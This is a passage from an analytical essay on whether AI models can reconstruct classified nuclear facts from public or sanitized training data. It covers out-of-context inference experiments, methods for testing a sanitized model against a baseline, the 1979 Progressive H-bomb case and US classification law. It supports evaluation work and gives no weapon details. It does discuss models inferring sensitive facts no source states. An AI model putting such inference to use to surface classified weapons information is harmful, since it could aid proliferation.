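The courts had in mind a foreign analyst patiently searching through files. Much of the protection for a combination of public facts came from the difficulty of finding them, since few people would read both the sealant patent and the trade directory, and fewer would think to compare them. A language model has trained on both and can answer a question about the sealant in seconds, even if the user doesn't know that either document exists.

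A model trained on two facts may not connect them. It may state each one correctly when asked and still overlook the danger of the fire. The reviewer therefore has to compare how often the sanitized model and the baseline make the connection.

The files might state the conclusion outright, in which case the model may be repeating it. They might discuss the resin and the factory on the same page without drawing the conclusion, which would teach the model to associate the two. Or they might contain many scattered measurements from which the model inferred something that no document states.

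### Experiments on unstated facts

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. In one experiment, they replaced the names of five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with labels such as "City 50337". They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known one. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. Several circles cross at one point, so the statements identify the city only in combination.

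The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model couldn't get the answer from a close neighbor. The researchers also added small errors to the distances to keep the model from matching them to figures it had memorized. Afterwards they asked the model which city the label stood for, without showing it any of the statements or letting it reason in writing. Averaged over ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had learned, assigning a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong choices came from neighboring countries.

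In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips, then checked whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to combine a lot of evidence. Their direct answers were often wrong, and a reviewer who looked only at those would have missed most of what the models had learned. But models trained on the 80% coin gave that figure a consistently higher probability, and the researchers used these probabilities to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

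The models were worse at more complicated tasks. After training on input-output pairs from 19 simple arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could often write out the rule, such as "add 14", but it struggled with rules that had more parts. When applying one learned function to the result of another, it beat the comparison score by only 6%. In a harder version, the training data mixed two functions without naming either, and the models did poorly, though still better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues also mention earlier research on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on a relationship stated in one direction could not state it in the other.

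The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety. Thousands of tidy statements about one city are very different from a patent and a directory entry that each appear once. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Both models are now several generations old, so a reviewer can't assume that a current model would fail where they did.

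These results suggest that a model might work out a secret again from the measurements behind it, even after the documents that state it are gone. If those measurements are public, an exact twin should work it out too, so the conclusion is not residue.

Later work suggests a less obvious way that classified training data could affect a model's answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. It also describes experiments in which models were trained on examples that agreed with one source and contradicted another, and then learned more from the source that had proved reliable. Suppose the classified tests of Sealant Q agree with one trade journal and contradict a web forum. Training on the tests could make the model rely more on the journal, even on subjects the tests never covered, and so change which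 public facts it combines. The reviewer might not find the resulting answers anywhere in the classified files.

### A test that supplies the pieces

When the sanitized model makes a connection more often than the baseline, the reviewer can give both models the public facts to find out what kind of help the sanitized model had. Suppose some batches of Sealant Q never harden, and the laboratory's classified tests established that the grease in Mixer R was the cause. Two public facts suggest the same cause. According to a textbook, traces of sulfur stop sealants of this type from hardening, and the mixer's service manual specifies Grease L but doesn't list its ingredients.

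Both models answer correctly 95% of the time when asked about each fact separately. Each model must therefore get both facts right in at least 90% of trials, since it misses each one in only 5%. When asked why the batches fail, the sanitized model gives the grease as the cause in 60% of trials and the baseline does so in 10%. Missing facts can't explain this gap of 50 percentage points, because both models answer the separate questions equally well.

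The reviewer now puts the two facts in the question and asks again. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| | Question alone | With both facts, first outcome | With both facts, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanitized model** | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| **Baseline** | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| **Gap** | 50 points | 10 points | 51 points |

In the first outcome, four-fifths of the gap disappears. The baseline could draw the conclusion from these facts but hadn't retrieved them from everything it had learned about sealants and mixers, so the classified training had mainly taught the sanitized model which facts were relevant. In the second outcome, the baseline is given both facts and still doesn't connect them, so the training probably taught the connection itself.

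If so, the reviewer can look for the missing link. Perhaps Grease L releases sulfur when warm, and only the classified tests show this. Adding this fact to the question should bring the baseline close to the sanitized model. If it does, the reviewer has narrowed a vague worry about combinations to a single fact and can check whether it is public.

The first outcome is not necessarily harmless. An outsider with a list of 20 true facts about the sealant and the mixer could choose 190 pairs. If all the pairs seem equally promising, knowing which one matters provides about 7.6 bits of information. "Selection" is also one of the grounds on which officials can classify a compilation under the nuclear rule. A model that reliably picks the right public facts may therefore have retained classified knowledge, even if anyone could finish the reasoning from those facts.

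The supplied facts are also a strong hint, because people usually have a reason to mention a mixer's grease. To see how much the hint matters, the reviewer can give the baseline all 20 facts in random order. If it still blames the grease in about half of the trials, the right pair is easy to find once the facts are together. If it does so in only 15%, most of the help came from the reviewer's choice of facts. The reviewer should also try two irrelevant facts, one of them about a different lubricant, in case any mention of lubricants makes the baseline blame the grease.

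A baseline that stays near 10% may be bad at using what it reads. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training statements into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed at the cities and the coins, although it had learned about both through training. Giving it 200 statements instead of 10 made little or no difference. The reviewer should therefore let both models reason at length, and first try the test on connections that are public but obscure. If the baseline can't make those connections either when given the relevant facts, its failure with the grease is weak evidence of what the classified files taught the other model.

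Even a clean result covers only one connection, so the reviewer should repeat the test with several twins, as with any single question. An expert should also check that the supplied facts are the right ones. The sanitized model may have identified the grease from other public information, such as a complaint about the same grease in a different machine. Asking the model to explain its answer could reveal this.

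### Where testing could stop

Nobody can test every combination of public facts. A list of 1,000 facts, far fewer than a real subject has, contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At one second per test, a computer would need about six days for the pairs and more than five years for the groups of three.

Starting from the classified conclusions is much more practical, because the reviewer doesn't need to guess which public facts a model might combine. Cleared experts can turn each relevant entry in the Energy Department's classification guides into an open question, such as why the batches fail. If the sanitized model reaches a classified conclusion much more often than the baseline, the reviewer can work back to the facts that led to it. This approach suits association well, because an association matters only if it produces a classified statement.

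The reviewer can also use the archive to choose which combinations to test. A computer could list pairs of public facts that appear together in classified reports but seldom in the same public document, such as the sulfur warning and the mixer's grease. These are the pairs whose connection the model is most likely to have learned from the files. The reviewer could test each of the most harmful pairs and a random sample of the rest. As with single facts, a clean sample would only limit how many of the listed pairs could have survived. The list would also miss connections spread across several reports.

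Compilations are harder to test, because a large collection can be valuable without leading to any single conclusion. The reviewer could ask both the sanitized model and the public model to produce the collection, such as a full history of sealant production, and have experts compare how complete and accurate the two versions are. If the sanitized model's version is no better, its classified training hasn't helped. Officials may still classify the collection, but then they have the same problem with the public model.

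Some combinations will remain that no guide covers and nobody thought to test. The reviewer has no authority to classify a new kind of compilation, and section 1045.125 already requires the Office of Classification, or an official with delegated authority, to review anything that may contain Restricted Data before its public release. It would make sense for that office to approve the list of conclusions, the size of the sample and the largest acceptable gap before testing begins. Just as agencies can always suggest another mosaic, a nervous official could always ask for another combination to be tested if no limit had been set in advance.

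The limit could be looser for a model that stays under the laboratory's control. If suppliers' staff use it through the laboratory's own computers, the laboratory can log their questions and look for anyone assembling classified information piece by piece. It can then correct or withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

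## The Progressive case: a secret worked out from public sources

The closest American courts have come to judging a nuclear secret assembled from public facts was in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked it out without access to any secrets. Government scientists swore that the article's central ideas were nowhere in public print, and two of them told the judge privately that someone with access to secret designs must have helped Morland. The case ended before any court decided who was right.

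### From the first interviews to the injunction

The magazine commissioned Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force officer, in 1978. He had taken only a few science courses at university. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and scientists, and visiting weapons plants and museums, often on tours the department had arranged. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two co-authors were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that doesn't design weapons. They reviewed Morland's draft for the magazine and then gave evidence on its side, so the book is a participants' account, though it draws heavily on the court record.

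In February 1979 Sam Day, the managing editor, sent the draft to outside reviewers. One of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens phoned the magazine to urge the editors not to print the article, and when they refused, he passed the draft to the Energy Department. The editors then submitted their final version themselves. According to the judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), it reached the department on 27 February with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. A direct answer would have told the editors which of Morland's guesses were right, and the department's "no comment" policy now forbids that kind of confirmation.

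Officials replied that part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. The local federal judge stepped aside because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order against publishing any Restricted Data in the article. The order was a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

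Warren heard both sides on 26 March and offered them mediation by a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer. They didn't agree to it, and that day he issued a preliminary injunction to keep the ban in place until a trial. He signed the formal findings on 28 March.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused. A court in Chicago heard its appeal in mid-September. By then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first entry that the department classified would win. Hansen also wrote a letter to Senator Charles Percy that gave his own version of the secret and asked why the government had not prosecuted certain prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed parts of it. The department classified the letter, but a small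 Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue.

### What the witnesses said about Morland's sources

The defense tried to give a public source for everything in the article. In sworn statements, Morland described his official interviews, attached encyclopedia diagrams and explained how he had moved from one idea to the next. He told the court that anyone could discover the whole story by "reading encyclopedias with a critical eye." One clue had come from a student at a talk he gave at the University of Alabama. The government censored the student's answer from the public court record until the case was over.

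Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that a competent physicist could start from a published diagram and reach the same ideas within hours. Seven other physicists supported this, but their statements were nearly identical and so carry less weight than independent ones. Ray Kidder's evidence was more valuable because he knew the right answer. He was a senior weapons physicist at Livermore who had once had extensive design responsibilities, and he called the government's main technical affidavit misleading and partly wrong.

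The government's most eminent witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs and chaired a panel that assessed other countries' nuclear weapons. Bethe swore that the article's concepts were not in the public literature and that he didn't believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them. After reading Morland's account of his sources, Bethe added that deriving the article from them would take "extensive analysis and creativity."

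The four Argonne physicists had formed their view of the draft before the government intervened. A couple of its ideas had not occurred to them, although none of them had ever tried to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. They found the ideas plausible and thought that any competent physicist who tackled the problem would probably deduce them, and that any well-qualified research group certainly would. They also saw serious errors, and they couldn't tell how closely Morland's diagrams resembled a real weapon.

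Bethe and the Argonne physicists contradicted each other less than it seemed at the time. Bethe was mainly describing what was in print, while the physicists were describing what a reader could work out from it. They did disagree about how much effort that would take, but nobody tested it. The physicists had made their estimates after reading Morland's answer, and a solution usually looks easier to people who have seen it. Similarly, according to a defense affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), people who work with classified information may find it hard to judge what others can deduce without it.

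A little evidence came from people who had tried without Morland's help. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at MIT, said he had easily deduced one of the disputed ideas in 1973. Rathjens had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design, and by Morland's later account none had managed it. These reports are compatible, because a workable design is much harder to produce than a basic idea.

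The government also suggested that Morland had not worked out the secret himself. In a secret affidavit, two of its experts, Jack Rosengren and William Grayson, said he must have had "a great deal of guidance" from someone with access to secret designs. They thought it significant that he cited no public source for many of his details. Morland and the editors couldn't read the affidavit because they had refused security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy. Their lawyers could read it but were not allowed to discuss it with them.

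Morland knew the outline of the charge and replied that he had never claimed to list everyone he spoke to or everything he read. He said he had worked by elimination, constantly asking knowledgeable people whether his diagrams were accurate. This explains the missing references, but it also means that people with clearances could have steered him by their reactions without telling him any secrets. The article might then have consisted entirely of public facts and guesses, yet owed some of its accuracy to people who knew the answer. DeVolpi and colleagues later read the government's secret analysis and found nothing in it to justify the charge, but they had no record of what people had told Morland.

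### Warren's reasons and the objections to them

Judge Warren did not need to decide where Morland got his ideas, because the government argued that under the born secret doctrine the article would contain Restricted Data even if it were entirely Morland's own work. Warren therefore focused on whether the ideas were already public and how much harm they could do.

He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not in "the public realm." He accepted that some of the material had appeared before in scattered places, but found that no other publication was as comprehensive, accurate and detailed, and that none correctly described the type of design the United States used.

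A finding that something is not public is only as reliable as the search behind it. Warren relied on written statements from experts who disagreed, and he heard none of them cross-examined. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested that he appoint independent experts, but he thought they would only add more opinions. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that Warren's finding largely repeats Rosengren's affidavit. The finding also leaves open whether a reader could have deduced the ideas from what was in print.

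Warren had a partial answer to this. He wrote that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed enough expertise to recognize what was relevant, and had needed to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. But most research requires the same things. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, objected that all invention combines facts in the public domain, so on the government's theory any new idea about atomic weapons would belong to the government from the start. Goodale was an executive at the *New York Times*, which had its own interest in the outcome. The defense quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had held in an earlier espionage case that condensing and rearranging public information does not give a foreign country the kind of advantage that the law forbids.

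Hand's view is too simple, because a good selection saves a reader a lot of work. Morland's background is a better reply to Warren. If Morland needed only six months and a few university science courses to make the selection, a foreign government's physicists could presumably do it faster. That reply fails if somebody helped him.

Warren cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor as an example of how much a skilled person can learn from public material. As the judge told the story, Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren concluded that a few people can acquire knowledge in this way that isn't obvious to others. The defense could have used the same example. If anyone with Taylor's ability could work out the figure from the photograph, silencing Taylor would have kept it only from people with less ability, and a country that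 wants a hydrogen bomb can hire able physicists. Taylor's case is also poor evidence of what someone can do without access to secrets, because he had studied such blasts for the British government during the war and had watched the test himself.

Warren worried that the article might let a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster by sparing it "blind alleys." He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had overlooked an elementary idea, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also argued that the information couldn't be as easy to obtain as the defendants claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American one. The number of countries is weak evidence, because many could have understood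 the ideas but lacked the industry, the materials or the wish to use them. His point about time is stronger, and even Tsipis, whose affidavit supported the magazine, agreed that the article could shorten another country's work, although he thought it contained far too little to build a weapon from.

However, the article could help scientists avoid dead ends only if they trusted it. Morland had no way to prove that his version was the right one among several, and DeVolpi and colleagues thought it had essentially no value to another country without official verification. This is probably a little too strong, since a good physicist could have checked some of his reasoning. But the government then supplied the verification. Senior officials swore in public affidavits that the article was accurate and sensitive, and the government's lawyers admitted in a secret memorandum that the lawsuit confirmed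 that the article was essentially correct.

The court's attempts at secrecy made matters worse. Censors removed the page numbers from the references in one of Postol's affidavits but left them in an identical list attached to another, so anyone who compared the two could see which pages mattered. Some of the government's secret filings were more sensitive than Morland's article because they included expert corrections of his mistakes. The court later released many of these papers, and DeVolpi and colleagues gave a copy of the unclassified file to the University of Chicago Libraries.

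Warren's most famous argument was about what he called the "disparity of risk." A mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, which could be repaired later, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." At the first hearing, he had said he would want to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

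This argument compares the size of two harms, but it does not say how much the injunction would do to prevent the larger one. Write *H* for the size of that harm, *p* for its probability if the magazine prints the article, and *q* for its probability if the court stops it. The expected harm that the injunction prevents is

(*p* − *q*) × *H*.

Warren was right that *H* is enormous, but if other countries can get the same ideas elsewhere, *p* and *q* are almost equal and the injunction achieves little. A judge who looked only at *H* would have to approve any restriction on nuclear information, even a useless one. Warren's argument still has some force, because even a tiny difference between *p* and *q*, multiplied by *H*, could outweigh the harm of delaying one magazine article.

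Warren also had to apply Justice Potter Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which required that the harm "surely result" from publication and be direct, immediate and irreparable. He held that the government had met this test, although his more specific findings mostly describe what the article "could" do. On appeal, several newspapers complained that he had misquoted Stewart by requiring only a likelihood of harm.

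### What turned out to be public

After March, Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, found a 1956 weapons progress report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had mistakenly declassified it and a similar 1958 report, and both had been publicly available for several years. In June the government conceded that the 1958 report disclosed all three concepts it had been calling the essential secret. Gerald Marsh, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that the 1956 report contained everything accurate in Morland's article and far more. The government replied that the article described several concepts that the report lacked or described less clearly.

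In a second opinion dated 15 June, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren ruled that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain. The government had removed them from the shelves as soon as it discovered the error. Warren couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them before then. Alexander DeVolpi, another of the Argonne physicists, swore that foreign visitors attending a meeting in the same building could easily have walked into the library and copied the reports.

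Warren also wrote in the opinion that by the March ruling he had already found public information on possibly two of the three concepts, so the injunction had depended mainly on the third.

Anyone who read one of those reports in the library learned a secret from an open source, whatever its legal status. The discovery therefore proves that a public route to the secret existed, but not that Morland took it. He seems to have used the 1956 report only later, when he published corrections to his article.

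The defense also submitted newspaper and magazine articles published since the injunction, including two by Joe Manning of the *Milwaukee Sentinel*. Warren dismissed them as speculation that touched on the ideas only vaguely. Even if he underrated them, they were poor evidence of what people could have deduced before the lawsuit, because by the end of April reporters knew that an amateur had found the answer and that the government thought it correct.

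Bethe and Kidder, meanwhile, were arguing about the same question in private letters. Kidder believed that Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the relevant information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a letter to Bethe on 1 May, he claimed that a group of scientists in another country would certainly deduce the secret if they considered a set of published articles together. Bethe answered that Kidder had correctly identified their disagreement, which was whether to consider the articles independently or together.

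Kidder thinks Bethe conceded in the tenth and last letter, a cryptic handwritten note. This is only one correspondent's reading, and neither side submitted the letters to the court. Kidder also knew the secret when he chose the articles, so his choice was a strong hint. He was sure that a systematic search would have found them anyway, but he didn't ask anyone without a clearance to try.

### Shared mistakes and familiar wording

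Days after the government withdrew, the *Washington Post* reported that officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets to the writers. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979), the suspicion arose partly because Manning's articles in the spring repeated some of the mistakes in Morland's. The *Sentinel*'s managing editor replied that Manning had not talked to anyone with a clearance, and that the two writers might have made the same mistakes because they "used the same public materials."

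The editor's explanation is plausible, and the suspicion had another weakness. A shared mistake suggests that two writers shared a source, but these were mistakes by the standard of the classified record, since Rosengren and Grayson had identified most of Morland's errors in their secret affidavits. Sharing a mistake that is absent from the classified files is evidence against the files as the source. The typist's error about Alloy K pointed to the files only because it was in them. Manning and Morland's mistakes could have come from a faulty reference book, a scientist who was guessing, or a careless leaker, so they don't rule out a leak. The obvious check was to look for the same mistakes in the public literature, but Babcock and O'Toole don't report that anyone did.

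Officials suspected Hansen because of his wording. One source told the *Post* that parts of his 18-page letter closely resembled passages in the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had clearances, looked for the resemblance and couldn't find it, though they had reason to think they were under suspicion themselves.

Hansen had in fact received help from a letter that the Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn in April, protesting that the government had confirmed Morland's description in public affidavits. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the letter also identified published sources of the secret. A Livermore physicist sent Hansen a copy, unaware that the Energy Department had classified it. Hansen had not seen Morland's article when he wrote to Percy, but he knew from the lawsuit that a writer could find the answer,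 and from the letter where to look. His success is therefore weak evidence of what an amateur could do alone.

In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. Some of its lawyers had thought that the accidental declassifications would undermine any criminal case, so the decision doesn't prove that nobody leaked.

### How much the ruling counts

Warren's opinion has little formal authority. To grant a preliminary injunction, he had to find only that the government had a reasonable likelihood of winning at trial and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and the trial never took place. The appeals court vacated the injunction after the government gave up, without deciding whether Warren had been right to grant it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says the opinion still provides precedent for court decisions about classification. Other judges may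 find its reasoning persuasive, but a district court's opinion doesn't bind them.

The case left several large questions open. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to "communicate" Restricted Data in certain circumstances. Goodale argued that "communicate" does not cover publishing, because a judge had read the word narrowly in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren disagreed, and no higher court reviewed the point. On appeal, the government also claimed that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. Hansen's letter gave the government a reason to drop the case before the judges could rule on this claim or on the born secret doctrine. DeVolpi and colleagues observe that the doctrine survived intact.

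Warren's findings about what was public deserve more caution than his reading of the law. He made them eighteen days after the government sued, and within three months the government had conceded that a report on open library shelves disclosed the whole secret. A court that used those findings today would be relying on a partial search of the literature available in 1979.

### Where a writer and a model differ

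Nobody could find out what Morland would have written without the interviews and plant visits, because he couldn't forget them and start again, and another journalist would have had different knowledge and luck. A laboratory with an exact twin of its model can come much closer to running that experiment, and can repeat it hundreds of times. Morland's single success is weak evidence of how often writers like him would succeed.

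In Morland's case, the parties disagreed about whether any classified information had reached him. If none had, the suspicion that he had used it was wrong. A laboratory can't use that defense for a sanitized model, which has certainly trained on classified files. The laboratory can look for a public source for every idea in an answer, as Morland tried to do, but a complete set of sources would show only that the model could have reached the answer without the files.

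The government was suspicious partly because Morland gave no reference for many details. Rosengren and Grayson thought this telling, since a writer can normally say where he read something. A model often can't, even when it learned the fact from an encyclopedia, so a missing reference in its output is hardly evidence of a classified source. A model also can't describe its reasoning under oath, at the risk of prosecution for lying, as Morland could.

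A reviewer can measure how often the twin combines the right articles, whereas Bethe and Kidder could only guess whether a reader would. Such a measurement would have settled much of the argument in 1979.

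## Deciding when a publicly trained model knows the same thing

Suppose the reviewer asks both models 100 times why Alloy K turns brittle. The sanitized model explains it correctly 71 times and the baseline 68 times, presumably because both can derive the explanation from the thesis on a related alloy. The same explanation is in the 1974 report, which is still classified, but the laboratory would like to call the explanation public and share the model.

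### Four possible findings

For each classified fact, the reviewer records whether each model produces it, then considers origin and release separately.

| Which model produces the fact | Origin | Release |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanitized model only** | The classified training is the likely source | Withhold the model or repair it |
| **Both** | The model didn't need the classified training | The answer may still be Restricted Data |
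| **Baseline only** | Sanitizing probably removed or suppressed the fact | The model doesn't give out the fact, but the gap may show what the laboratory removed |
| **Neither** | No sign that the model kept the fact | This fact is no obstacle, if the test was good enough to find it |

To count as both knowing a fact, the two models must produce it about equally often and with about the same confidence. If the sanitized model gave a fact in 62 attempts and the baseline in 20, both would have produced it, but residue would probably account for most of the difference.

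A finding of "both" means that the classified training wasn't necessary for the sanitized model to produce the answer. The model may still have learned the answer from the report instead of working it out from the thesis, but this matters little in practice because a model retrained without the report would still produce it.

An exact twin is also not quite a publicly trained model. It may have trained on thousands of unclassified but unpublished laboratory papers, and one of those might contain the clue. The twin is the right comparison for deciding where an answer came from, but to find out what outsiders can already get, the reviewer has to ask the best public models the same question.

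If those models also give the explanation, the reviewer has discovered that a commercial product reveals classified information. The reviewer can tell the Energy Department, but the "no comment" policy forbids telling the developer's uncleared staff which answer contained it.

### Secrets that private people produce

The procedure for classifying an answer depends on who produced it. Under Section 1045.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, information that someone generated privately, without a government contract, can be classified only by a written decision of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who can't delegate it. The public notice that follows must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The Department of Energy adopted this rule in 1998, after public interest groups criticized the idea of classifying private information, according to the Federation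 of American Scientists newsletter *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001).

The rule could protect a company that trained a model on library books, but it wouldn't protect a laboratory's sanitized model, because the weapons laboratories work under government contracts. The same sentence about Alloy K might therefore need a ruling from a classification official if it came from the laboratory's model, and the Secretary's signature if it came from the company's.

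The clearest case is SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company began developing in 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. A notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified certain elements of the process. Officials worried that SILEX might make enrichment cheaper for weapons as well as for power plants. The owners didn't contest the decision, so no court reviewed it. Commercial interest continued after the classification, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina, as FAS reported.

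FAS corrected its earlier claim that SILEX was the only case of its kind. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Classification, knew of at least one other, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another laser method. The correction gives no date or company for that case. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also considered some of the laser fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified.

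The KMS case is harder to categorize. The physicist Keith Brueckner believed he had found a new way to produce fusion energy with lasers, and the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel backed him. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on a lecture by Alex Wellerstein, reports that the government ordered them to stop in October 1969. Officials thought the idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb and suspected Brueckner of trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor. The Livermore physicist John Nuckolls had been working in secret on a different approach since 1960.

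Brueckner gave his side to Wellerstein (2008) in *Interview of Keith Brueckner*. He had learned how the hydrogen bomb worked while consulting at Los Alamos in 1953, but said he wasn't thinking about it when his calculations produced their surprising result. He accepted that this knowledge had influenced his early designs in some way. He remembered the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear secrets, as strict but reasonable, and said it delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a different impression.

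KMS is a doubtful example of privately generated information because the Defense Department had paid for some of Brueckner's early studies and he once had access to the secrets in question. His position was much like a sanitized model's, because he reached an answer that an outsider might also have reached and couldn't say how much his classified knowledge had helped.

In an internal note, the Atomic Energy Commission (1970) observed that scientists outside its program, some of them abroad, were doing extensive work on laser fusion, and that some researchers seemed to be following the same paths as its weapons designers. The commission argued there that its definition of Restricted Data applied to all American citizens, not just people working for the government. FAS reports that in 1972 the commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated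 a process, so that it could advise them on classification. An AI developer would find a similar duty hard to meet, because uncleared staff can't tell when a model has produced a real secret.

FAS distinguishes these cases from the *Progressive* dispute. Howard Morland's article concerned information that the government had already generated and classified, whereas SILEX was a new invention. The distinction could matter a great deal for AI. If a public model devised a new enrichment process, the Secretary would presumably have to sign a determination. If it worked out why Alloy K turns brittle, the government could argue that the fact had been classified since 1974 and needed no new decision. The regulation partly supports this argument because it distinguishes information from the medium that carries it. A developer could reply that its model generated the explanation privately, which is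 the situation section 1045.90 describes. No court appears to have chosen between these readings.

### Whether the Atomic Energy Act reaches AI models

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear weapon might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had trained only on public sources. If officials suspected this, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs. They worry most about open weights, because nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it. They add that the Atomic Energy Act may override state laws on the subject, such as the nuclear provisions of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

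The written-determination rule is an obstacle to this argument if a model's output counts as privately generated. The Secretary could sign a decision about one enrichment process, but not about every answer a model can produce. Classifying the whole weights file would need only one decision. However, if the notice identified the model, as the SILEX notice identified the process, anyone who read it would know which file to download.

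This protection for developers also exists only in a regulation. If the Energy Department gave the regulation an expiry date and let it lapse, the requirement for the Secretary's signature would lapse too. In July 2026 the department had no timetable for deciding on its proposal to add an expiry date, according to Foley & Lardner.

A conviction would also require proof of intent to injure the United States, or of reason to believe that someone would use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think this may be easier to prove than it sounds. In their reading, Judge Warren assumed the magazine had the required reason to believe once he had found the article potentially harmful. They suggest that developers' own warnings could count against them, and quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models were substantially closer to posing real nuclear and other weapons risks.

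A general warning seems a weak basis for a conviction, since a developer can expect models to become dangerous without knowing that a particular answer is true, let alone classified. The case is stronger if government testers tell a company that its model reveals a secret and the company releases the weights anyway. This gives developers a reason not to cooperate with testing, because prosecutors could later use the results to show what a developer knew. A laboratory that releases a model after a review has even less of an excuse, because its own reviewers have identified the classified answers.

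The First Amendment is a further obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they regard a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, and treat the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research. If they are right about weights, a court might let the government block the release of weights more readily than the publication of an article. A developer could still object that people use the weights to produce text, which Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects. These arguments don't help a weapons laboratory much, because a government that declines to release its own model isn't silencing a private speaker.

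The constitutionality of classifying private nuclear information remains essentially untested in court, because the *Progressive* injunction was temporary and nobody contested the SILEX decision. The U.S. House report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined the subject, along with secret patents and cryptography, but the definition of Restricted Data still covers "all data".

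Zhang and Henderson's prediction that a court would probably hold a model liable therefore seems too strong for an ordinary commercial chatbot. It is more plausible when a developer publishes weights after officials have warned that those weights contain a specific secret.

Their argument also assumes that a model can work out secrets from public text, which not everyone accepts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says a language model is only as good as its training data. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that if Anthropic's Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter to stop it revealing them is pointless. That doesn't follow from lack of access alone, because models can infer facts that no training document states, as the experiment with the renamed cities showed. But Khlaaf may be right about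 many particular secrets, and if a baseline repeatedly failed to produce a fact, that would be evidence for her view.

### What the government has done so far

Officials have mostly responded by testing models, and no agency appears to have used the Act against an AI developer. Axios reported that a presidential memorandum in October 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. NNSA then helped build a classifier for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic already runs on Claude's traffic, according to the company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

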